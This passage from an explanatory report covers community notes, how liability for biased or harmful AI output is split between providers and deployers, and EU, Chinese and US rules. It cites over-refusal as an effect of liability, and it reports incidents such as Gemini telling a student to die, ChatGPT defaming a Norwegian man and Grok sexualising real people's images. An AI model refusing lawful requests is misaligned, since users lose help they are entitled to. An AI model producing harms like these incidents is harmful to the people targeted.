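The delay comes from both writing and rating notes. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that it typically took 6 to 7 hours for someone to write a note and another 6 to 7 for raters to reach a verdict. X has allowed AI systems to write notes since July 2025, but people still rate them, so the change can shorten only the first wait.

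Most misleading posts on X never get a visible Community Note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined before the November 2026 American midterm elections.

Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with its own version of community notes in 2025. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. After a year and a half, Meta counted 1.4 million contributors but only about 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, warns that volunteers may lose interest if their notes rarely appear.

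Fact-checking notes seem to influence readers more than the users whose posts they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 posts with visible notes to a similar number whose notes had stayed hidden, and found no detectable reduction in later misleading posts by the corrected users.

Counterspeech is harder to assess, because its main audience may be people who read an exchange without joining it. *Addressing Antivaccine Sentiment on Public Social Media Forums Through Web-Based Conversations* studied trained volunteers and professionals who replied to antivaccine comments on Facebook pages. The researchers could count reactions and further comments, which show that people noticed the replies but not whether the replies persuaded anyone. They had no data on silent readers.

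Notes and counterspeech also depend on other people seeing the original message. Many people can see posts on X, including pictures Grok publishes there, but most chatbot replies have a single reader. If a chatbot gives someone a slanted account of rent control in a private conversation, nobody can add a note, and the same slant can recur in thousands of conversations without public argument.

### Independence, habit and time

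Public debate can include competing voices only if people are free to disagree and able to find reliable information. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised the company to keep Community Notes out of countries with repressive governments or organised disinformation networks until it could show that its safeguards worked. The Board said contributors should ideally have independent media to draw on and no fear of retaliation.

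The board also warned that an algorithm may account for only one division in a society. For example, if it looks for agreement between two political camps that belong to the same ethnic majority, it could publish a misleading note about a minority that both camps dislike. Agreement between opponents is good evidence only if the raters include the people affected.

People also have to use more than one source, and many do not. Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website. They also cite surveys in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought fact-checkers were biased. Notes partly avoid this problem because they appear on the post itself. A chatbot could similarly link to outside sources that contradict its answer, though users would still have to open the links.

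Brandeis's condition about time remains the hardest to meet. According to Laprevotte, the typical professional fact-check during the 2022 American midterms appeared four days after the false story. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites the think tank Demos, which found that notes were largely invisible to users during the British riots of summer 2024 and failed to limit the false claims that fuelled them. Brandeis accepted that an emergency could justify suppressing speech. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* makes a similar exception for misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, which the company still removes.

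A debate about rent control can continue for years, and a jobseeker can discuss a chatbot's suggestions with a counsellor before choosing a course. But someone with an eating disorder who gets dieting tips from a chatbot late at night may act on them before anyone else knows about them.

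## Arguments over who should be responsible

If a charity's chatbot gives dieting tips to someone with an eating disorder, several parties have contributed to the harm. Somebody wrote the diet pages the model learned from, a provider trained the model, and the charity offered the chatbot to people for whom those tips are dangerous. Asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, who had a duty to prevent it, or who should pay for it.

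The questions of who caused a harm, who could have prevented it and who should pay for it often have different answers. If a charity's chatbot gives harmful diet advice, the person who wrote a diet page it drew on is part of the cause but could not have stopped the chatbot. A visitor who happens to notice the fault could warn the charity, but few people would make her pay if she didn't. An insurer may pay for a harm that it neither caused nor could have prevented. Debates about AI often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, as when Zhang argues that chatbots mostly reflect society's biases and concludes that their makers should not carry the burden alone.

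### How people divide the blame

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people connect these questions. In the study, 199 Americans read short accounts of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or an AI system that deleted a firm's data. They said whether the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system itself had each contributed to the harm, and whether each had an obligation and the capacity to prevent it. They then divided the fault among the four.

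Participants' judgments of each party's obligation and capacity predicted which party got more blame, but not how much. When a participant thought one party had more obligation and capacity than another, that party got at least as much of the blame in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. When a participant gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

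About 36% of participants put some of the fault on the AI system in at least one case. A machine can't pay compensation, so the researchers then asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Three people who had given the same first answer about the leaked manuscript went different ways:

| | Victim | User | Deployer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
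| Deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| Victim and user take more than that | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this was proportional growth, as in the third row, but 27% of those answers showed a shift beyond that. Many American courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so on a loss of $100,000 the victim in the second row would collect $90,000 and the victim in the last row $75,000.

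The experiment used short written cases and no jury discussion, so it is only a rough guide to real verdicts. It also treats the AI company as a single party, because Nguyen and colleagues expect providers and deployers to divide liability by contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a contract does not help the person harmed. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, adds that the largest developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms. Contracts therefore reflect bargaining power, which is a poor basis for assigning duties.

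### Five grounds for a duty

The most common argument is that responsibility should fall on whoever controls the system. The Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that providers should bear more liability than operators when the providers control the system's safety features and know more about its data and testing. The premise is that whoever can change a system can make it safer, which favours placing the duty on a provider that hosts its own model.

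That premise weakens once somebody else can change the model. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), an AlgorithmWatch policy brief on sexual deepfakes, proposes holding providers and deployers liable only if they lacked adequate safeguards. Another firm that removed those safeguards would become liable. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a similar shift. This is fair when the removal is deliberate, but Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and a deployer may not know it has done this. If the fine-tuning happens on the provider's servers, the provider can test the result and so keeps part of the duty.

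One argument for making deployers responsible is that they know the context in which a model is used, and nobody can prevent a harm they can't recognise. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* gives the example of a model asked to write a product review. The model has no way to distinguish a real customer from a spammer, but the shop that receives the review can check whether the account bought anything. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that the maker of a single-purpose tool can foresee most of its harms, while the developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual harm.

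A deployer can recognise a bad result without being able to explain it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that deployers depend on providers for information about the model. Deployers' knowledge of context is therefore a better reason to make them responsible for noticing and reporting problems than for fixing them. That knowledge matters least for output that is unacceptable everywhere, such as sexual images of children.

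A third ground for assigning responsibility is the cost of prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes its rule from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law: liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in doing so. The rule can place liability on anyone in the chain, but it assumes that someone can estimate the costs and that the party with the lowest cost will then act.

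One argument for making providers and commercial deployers responsible is that they profit from the product. A company that keeps the income from a product while other people bear the harm will sell too much of it, and making the company pay for the harm adds that cost to the price. This argument is persuasive for an app that sells AI-generated nude images of real people. It fails for the Austrian employment service, which ran its careers chatbot as a public service, and for a university that gives a model away. Companies that profit also can't always fix the problem. Chip makers, for example, earn money from almost every large model but can't correct its stereotypes.

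The last ground, ability to compensate, favours a claim against the richest company in the chain or its insurer. The premise is that injured people should be compensated even when the main wrongdoer has no money. An American judge argued in 1944 that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Under a rule called joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full award from any defendant who was partly at fault. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and the fault is 98% a bankrupt user's, 1% a large company's and 1% the victim's own. The victim can collect $99,000 from the company under this rule, but only $1,000 if each defendant pays its own share.

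Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI start-ups, wants each defendant to pay only its own share of damages. Its paper *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* argues that start-ups are least able to absorb large judgments for harms they only partly caused. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception in the victim's favour, with joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This seems a reasonable compromise because it would not apply to careful start-ups.

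A company that can pay for harm can't necessarily prevent it, and responsibility for compensation can be completely separated from responsibility for prevention. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes no-fault schemes that compensate people quickly without deciding whom to blame. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the American vaccine fund, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government makes no finding that a vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund would suit cases where nobody can prove which company's component was at fault. But if every company paid the same levy, none would save money by fixing its product.

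### A bias that costs €5 million

The cheapest remedy depends on who actually acts. In a hypothetical case, a bias in one model causes €5 million of harm a year, spread evenly over 500 deployers, so each accounts for €10,000. The provider can spend €1 million to remove 60% of the harm everywhere, or each deployer can spend €4,000 to remove 90% of its own share.

| Who acts | Harm removed | Cost | Net gain |
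|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | €3 million | €1 million | €2 million |
| All 500 deployers | €4.5 million | €2 million | €2.5 million |
| 250 deployers | €2.25 million | €1 million | €1.25 million |
| Provider and all deployers | €4.8 million | €3 million | €1.8 million |

Each deployer that acts adds €5,000 in net benefit, so action by deployers alone does more good than the provider's fix alone only if more than 400 of the 500 take part. If the provider and all 500 deployers act, the net benefit is lower than if only the provider or only the deployers did, because after the provider's fix each deployer would spend €4,000 to remove €3,600 of the €4,000 of harm it has left.

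Harm is rarely spread so evenly. Suppose 50 of the deployers screen job applicants and account for half of the harm, €50,000 each, while the other 450 run entertainment chatbots. The provider's fix still gains €2 million, but it leaves €20,000 of harm at each recruiter. A recruiter can remove €18,000 of that by spending €4,000. If the recruiters add their own fix and the other deployers don't, the total gain is €2.7 million, more than in any row of the table. In this example, the best arrangement is a general duty on the provider and an additional one on deployers in high-stakes work.

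None of them will necessarily act, because the harm falls on other people. Suppose a company has to compensate only the share $\rho$ of the harm that victims manage to prove. In the evenly spread case, a fix pays for itself when

$$\text{provider: } 3{,}000{,}000\,\rho>1{,}000{,}000,\qquad \text{deployer: } 9{,}000\,\rho>4{,}000$$

The provider acts if victims recover more than a third of their losses from it, and a deployer acts if they recover more than 44% from it. If the law splits compensation equally between the two companies, the thresholds rise to 67% and 89%, because a company that prevents harm saves only half of the compensation. Splitting compensation can therefore weaken both companies' incentives to act. A rule that makes a company liable for failing to take a worthwhile precaution avoids this problem, provided a court can tell which precautions were worthwhile.

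The provider's 60% also holds only if its fix carries over to the deployers' products, and experiments on bias transfer have given mixed results. If the fix removed only 30% of the harm, its net gain would fall to €0.5 million. The table also leaves out side effects. In its guide, a16z concedes that companies are better placed than users to change a model, but argues that their precautions often make the product less useful. If the provider's fix made the model worse for some legitimate uses and cost each deployer €2,000 in lost usefulness, it would halve the provider's €2 million gain.

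### When a rule for one company changes another's behaviour

The example treats the companies' decisions as independent, but a provider may do less if it knows that the law will force its customers to do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game. A provider first brings a product to safety level $s_0$. A deployer then raises it to $s_1$, and they share revenue that grows with the final level. Costs rise with the square of each company's contribution. In a simplified version with equal revenue shares and convenient numbers, the payoffs are

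$$U_{\text{provider}}=2s_1-s_0^2,\qquad U_{\text{deployer}}=2s_1-(s_1-s_0)^2$$

| Minimum safety required | Provider's level $s_0$ | Final level $s_1$ | Provider's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployer 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Provider 1.2, deployer 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With no rule, the provider and the deployer each contribute 1 to the product's safety. A weak rule that requires the deployer to bring the product to 1.8 makes it less safe, even though it was already above that level. The provider can now contribute nothing, because the deployer must reach 1.8 anyway and still makes a small profit. The provider gains from this, and the deployer is worse off. Minimum levels for both companies prevent this, and in this example they leave both better off than with no rule.

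Laufer and colleagues prove that, in a wide range of games between an AI provider and a deployer, weak rules on deployers alone can backfire by leading the provider to invest less in safety. The result holds only if the provider would have invested in safety voluntarily and the deployer can still make a profit, so it is most relevant to faults that drive customers away. If users like a chatbot's political slant, the provider may never have spent anything on correcting it, and a rule for deployers can't reduce that spending. Writing in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer cautions that the model does not evaluate any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best.

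### Rival proposals for dividing the duties

Supporters of duties on providers point to providers' control over their models and to the difficulty victims have in proving a claim. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for developers of the most powerful models, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence or a defect. It argues that developers hold the evidence and victims cannot get it, and it compares developers' work to blasting and storing explosives. That comparison is meant for catastrophes such as an AI-assisted bioweapon and does not fit a chatbot that stereotypes nurses. The argument about evidence still applies to biased outputs, because one jobseeker cannot see how a model treats thousands of others.

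Williams and colleagues propose a more limited duty, under which providers would have to reduce the risks that arise when other firms modify their models. There would be voluntary guidance for everyone, and targeted rules for the firms that modify models would be held in reserve. One reason is that the website Hugging Face alone hosts over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and no regulator could inspect them all. They warn that providers might respond by restricting modifications too much.

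The opposing view is that the law should regulate how models are used rather than the models themselves. a16z's *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development* draws an analogy with hammers: the law punishes someone who attacks another person with one, but has no special rules for making them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argues that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, and that if the law required such a guarantee, only large companies could afford to build general tools. He would instead regulate high-risk applications, for example in healthcare and criminal justice. AEI's *Regulating AI Hypothetically and in Reality* predicts that making developers responsible for later uses would suppress beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

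The hammer analogy works best for deliberate misuse. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters, there is a wrongdoer to punish, and the chatbot did what the fraudster wanted. Biased output usually has no such wrongdoer. The woman who asked the Austrian careers chatbot for advice did nothing wrong, and the employment service had specified gender equality. Unlike the maker of a hammer, a provider that hosts its model can also change it after the sale.

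Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* agrees with critics that regulating the use of AI often leads to much broader regulation than regulating models does. There are far more users and deployers of AI than companies training large models, so a rule for each kind of use would reach many firms that have never trained one.

Others would give duties to both developers and deployers. BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, supports clear obligations for each according to its role, with liability for failing to meet them. It opposes strict liability, which would cost its members more. Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who wants the law to clarify liability so that both developers and deployers take reasonable care.

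Raman and colleagues make the most specific proposal for addressing bias. They reject fixed targets, such as a rule that a general model must select each group at no less than 80% of another group's rate, because what is fair depends on how people use the model. They would instead require both sides to gather and disclose information.

- Providers would study which biases survive training and fine-tuning, and disclose which deployers use their models. A provider without the money for such research would release enough information for outsiders to do it.
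- Deployers would test their finished products before and after release. They would disclose what people use the products for, how the products adapt to individual users, and which social groups those users belong to. Some of this would go only to auditors or public agencies.

The main purpose of identifying which products share a model is to stop providers and deployers from blaming each other. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a fault came from the provider or from a deployer's changes. Raman and colleagues would demand more where the possible harm is severe, where people can't avoid the system, where many people use it, or where the burden falls on particular groups. Providers would still have to fix obvious failures, such as a dataset in which every picture of a group is offensive.

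Information does not remove harm by itself, as they acknowledge, and collecting data on users' race or sexuality can expose the people it is meant to protect. But the other proposals depend on information. In the €5 million example, nobody would know that the provider's fix removes 60% of the harm and a deployer's fix removes 90% without measuring both.

On a broader view, responsibility extends beyond these companies. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that a model's judgement comes from the people who wrote its data, ranked its replies, drafted its principles and set its safety thresholds. Singhal adds that safety depends on the laws, training and norms that govern how people use a technology, as well as on the technology itself.

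This gives schools, regulators and professional bodies a role, but it risks leaving nobody with a definite duty. Mozilla (2025) calls this AI's "problem of many hands". According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, *AI Liability Along Value Chain* (2025), a report Mozilla commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila found that the number of parties and the opacity of AI systems make it hard to say what each party should have done. Singhal's test helps here because it would hold people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The company that wrote the raters' guidelines has all three, unlike someone whose forum post ended up in the training data, who has none.

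### Too many refusals, or no redress

A common objection to liability is that it makes companies block lawful speech. a16z's guide says that a provider trying to nearly eliminate its legal risk might refuse whole subjects, make users choose from preset prompts, or give only generic answers. The guide also argues that the US Constitution's protection of free speech probably covers AI outputs.

The economic part of this argument doesn't depend on any constitution. Suppose an answer about drug doses is worth 50 cents to the person asking and earns the company 1 cent. One in 100,000 such answers leads to an injury costing €10,000, so the expected harm is 10 cents per answer. The answer does more good than harm, but a company that must pay for every injury loses an average of 9 cents per answer. It will refuse to answer, because it pays for all of the harm and receives little of the benefit. The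 same could happen with contested political questions, where a refusal may cost the company almost nothing.

Full immunity produces the opposite mistake, because a company can profit from giving an answer that is expected to do more harm than good. If the injury happened once in 1,000 times, the expected harm would be €10 for an answer worth 50 cents, yet an immune company would still gain 1 cent by giving it. In the terms of Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, the injured person might get the harm stopped or the output corrected, but would receive no reparation, meaning compensation.

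a16z does not ask for complete immunity. It wants the law to presume that the user is liable for an output they requested, unless the provider is clearly at fault, for example because it designed the product to break the law. This works for a user who asks for a threat. It fails the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered his children. He was the only user involved and had asked an innocent question, and OpenAI had not designed the system to defame him. Under such a presumption he could struggle to make anyone pay.

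Liability for inadequate safeguards, as AlgorithmWatch proposes for deepfakes, is more balanced. A company that had taken reasonable care could answer questions about doses without paying for every rare injury, while a company with no effective checks would still have to compensate its victims. People injured despite reasonable care would need another source of compensation, such as a no-fault fund. Haykel also describes proposals that offer immunity in exchange for outside audits and transparency, which encourage precautions but don't compensate victims on their own.

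### Harms that nobody can claim for

All these forms of liability depend on someone making a claim. A person whose picture Grok altered knows about it and can complain, but if millions of people each read a slightly slanted account of rent control, none of them has lost enough to sue.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, looked for signs of this difference in what companies tell investors. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a misleading filing can make them liable. A harm to outsiders belongs in a filing only if it is likely to hurt the company too. The filings therefore roughly record which harms companies expect to hurt their own business.

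The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems. They used language models to sort the incidents and passages from the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had suitable filings from both before and after, they checked whether those filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

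The filings covered half of the incidents by type. They covered 67% of system failures, such as errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to the information environment, democracy or the distribution of power. For example, Google's filings covered by type an incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but missed a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

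Among the 13 companies involved in both kinds of incident, filings made beforehand were still far more likely to mention system failures than harms to society, so the gap does not seem to come from a few unusual companies. Chance does not explain it either. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, prior filings covered 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in the actual data.

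Allmendinger and colleagues infer that companies report a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or seek compensation, and filings covered more of those incidents, though still fewer than half. Harms spread across the public rarely give any individual a claim. If the inference is right, lawsuits will do little to make companies correct a political slant or preserve a variety of views, even where the total harm is large.

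One of the study's results complicates this explanation. Filings missed 85% of incidents of stereotyping and other representational harm before 2024, but only 3% after that. Few people can sue over a stereotype, so publicity, regulation or fear of losing customers may also lead companies to list a harm. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new European rules, and the study cannot separate their effects. Over the same period, filings still missed 96% of the harms to society.

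The study covers only what companies disclosed, so some may have borne costs from incidents without reporting them. Some matches are also loose, because almost half of the valid ones rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Google's parent, Alphabet. The sample also includes driver-assistance systems and other AI besides chatbots and image generators.

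Deployers appear to give these risks less attention than providers do. Companies that had only provided the system had already disclosed the relevant risk in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, which can miss risks specific to AI. This gap is a problem for any plan that relies on deployers to notice harm because they are closest to it.

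Allmendinger and colleagues want companies to disclose harms to the public as well as risks to investors, and want public authorities to impose fines where no individual can bring a claim. Fines would give companies a financial reason to act, and they suit cases where the authority can point to a clear failure. They are more dangerous when used against political slant, because an official would have to decide what counts as balanced and could punish companies for views the government dislikes. The information duties that Raman and colleagues propose carry less of that risk. A regulator could require a provider to publish how people on each side of 20 disputed policies rate its answers, without telling it what those answers should be.

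## How laws and courts assign responsibility

No major legal system has a single rule for biased or harmful AI output. A company may have to document its training data under one law and may be liable for a false statement under another that long predates chatbots. These rules cover different points in the AI value chain, and some do not apply yet.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is among the broadest AI laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended it. Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. OpenAI is a provider, and the Austrian employment service probably is too, because it had its careers chatbot built and runs it under its own name.

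### Rules on training

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies such as OpenAI that supply general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Their documentation must describe any methods they used to detect biases in the data, but these duties do not require them to correct a bias they find.

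Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include serious effects on fundamental rights. In practice, discrimination gets less attention than other dangers. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice under which they always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

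The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 went further. It would have required companies to train and design generative models with adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law, and to examine their training data for biases and take suitable measures against them. After negotiations with member states, neither remained a general duty. The duty on unlawful content would have been hard to meet through training alone, because whether a sentence is defamatory or incites hatred often depends on the facts and on the country. The duty on data would have addressed stereotypes more directly, most of which are lawful and so fell outside the first duty.

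Testing for bias can require data that privacy law protects. For example, a company may need to know users' ethnic origin to find out whether a chatbot treats ethnic groups differently. EU law generally forbids companies to process such "special categories" of personal data, which also include religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation.

Article 4a, which the European Union added in July, creates an exception. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must secure the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems outside the high-risk category, to look for bias.

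The exception also has a drawback for companies that share a model, because they must not pass the sensitive data on or let anyone else see it. A deployer that finds unequal treatment could presumably report its overall results to the model provider, but not the individual records behind them. The provider would then have to reproduce the fault with its own data. Sex is not one of the special categories, so the Austrian employment service did not need this exception to compare its answers to women and men.

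China regulates training data more directly. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied to services offered to the public. Companies must use lawful sources, try to make their data more accurate and diverse, and take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other traits when they choose data and design algorithms. Under a technical document from February 2024, companies should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

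The Chinese definition of harmful material covers incitement to subvert state power as well as violence and ethnic hatred, so the filter that removes abuse also removes dissent. The 5% limit is also a doubtful way to reduce abuse. A forum like 4chan would almost certainly exceed it, yet Li and colleagues found that small models trained on some 4chan posts became less toxic after preference training than models trained on none.

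The US federal government influences training mainly as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The model should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. It should also be ideologically neutral, meaning that its developer has not deliberately built partisan judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini had done.

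In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and obtain basic documents from the seller, including a usage policy and a description of the model. Agencies also need a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more detail, such as how the company trained the model and tested it for bias. A seller that breaks the terms can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing the model.

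The order does not cover private chatbots, but a company that sells agencies the same model it sells everyone else has a reason to adjust that model for all its customers. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a neutrality test with a passing score. A company can comply partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications and evaluations, which resembles the information duties that Raman and colleagues propose. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. This takes a side in a current political dispute, so a company that followed the order closely could still seem biased to many Americans.

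### High-risk uses and cooperation between companies

The AI Act's strictest duties on bias concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess students or decide who receives public benefits. Their providers will have to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and prevent or reduce them. Deployers will have to monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it. Many public bodies will also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it.

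Most of these duties were to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
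| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. An employer could therefore buy a screening tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the rules applying. The rules may never apply to the Austrian careers chatbot, because the employment category covers recruitment and decisions about workers, not general careers information.

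Under existing equality law, an employer that rejects a woman because of her sex is discriminating, whether a manager or a program made the choice. The software's supplier may also be responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let discrimination claims against a supplier of screening software proceed in 2024, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software.

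Article 25 of the AI Act deals with systems that another company changes or puts to a new use. Suppose an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original maker stops being the provider of that particular system. The maker still has to help. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the usual name for the July amendments, lists what this includes:

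- enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess whether the system complies;
- information about known limitations and the ways the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing.

A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model and other components, setting out what information and access they will give it. Authorities will be able to fine companies that break either duty.

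Article 25 addresses the problem that Reed and colleagues described, in which model providers know a model's faults but deployers know how it is used. Under a large exception, however, the original maker owes the employer neither documentation nor cooperation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a large company can do in its standard terms. Suppliers of general-purpose models must still give some information to firms that build on them, but that duty does not include access for testing. Article 25 is also among the postponed provisions, so companies cannot rely on it before December 2027.

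Supervision is divided similarly. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive authority over most systems made by the same corporate group as their underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most others. If the Austrian chatbot gave biased advice, an Austrian authority would supervise the chatbot and the Commission would supervise OpenAI's model.

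### The ban on sexual images made without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers video and audio, and it places different duties on providers and deployers. It came after Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people in huge numbers.

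A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the system was intended for something else but three conditions hold:

- the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result;
- a user can obtain it without significant technical modification;
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

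The preamble to the amendments gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking requests and outputs with classifiers, and acting on complaints. A provider can therefore choose how to combine training and moderation. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Releasing a feature with no effective checks would break the ban, but a single image that gets past good safeguards normally would not.

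This is close to the liability rule that AlgorithmWatch proposed for deepfakes. It also revives part of the Parliament's 2023 draft for two kinds of content that are usually clearly unlawful, but does not require the safeguard to be part of the model's training.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A clothing shop that uses an image generator for its catalogue does not have to check that the provider's safeguards are adequate, and it is not liable if the generator produces a nude picture by accident. This puts the duty to prevent misuse on the provider, which can change the system. But a deployer that notices weak safeguards and ignores them does not break the ban either, as long as its own purpose is lawful.

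Many of the people who make these images are not deployers under the AI Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses an app to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph does not break this ban, so national criminal law has to deal with the case. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise sharing such images publicly where this is likely to cause serious harm.

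The ban is also narrower than public debate about Grok might suggest. It covers depictions of exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and of sexually explicit activity. The European Union expressly excluded realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are not visible. Many requests to Grok were for bikinis, and the ban would not cover a system that put a real woman in an ordinary bikini without her consent. Other laws, such as those on privacy and a person's right to their own image, may still apply.

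Providers of models with published weights must correct reported misuse only as far as is reasonable given how they released the model. They are not responsible if a user has to make a significant technical modification to get the forbidden images. The regulation does not specify whether a small amount of fine-tuning counts as significant, and the answer could determine the outcome of most cases involving these models.

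According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop nudification apps from spreading on their services.

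Those requests matter because some makers of these apps may be beyond the reach of European authorities. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. These counts include old search entries whose content may never have existed. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. More worrying for enforcement, 22 members had their names on "gateway" pages, which showed a person's biography or portrait beside links to tools that could digitally undress them.

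Most of this material is on small sites, often hosted outside the EU, while the strongest European duties apply to the largest platforms. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway pages too, and legal duties for app stores, payment companies and web hosts. They also point out that EU law sets no deadline for removing sexual deepfakes, whereas new American and British rules require removal within 48 hours. A deadline helps once an image exists, but the victim usually has to find the image first.

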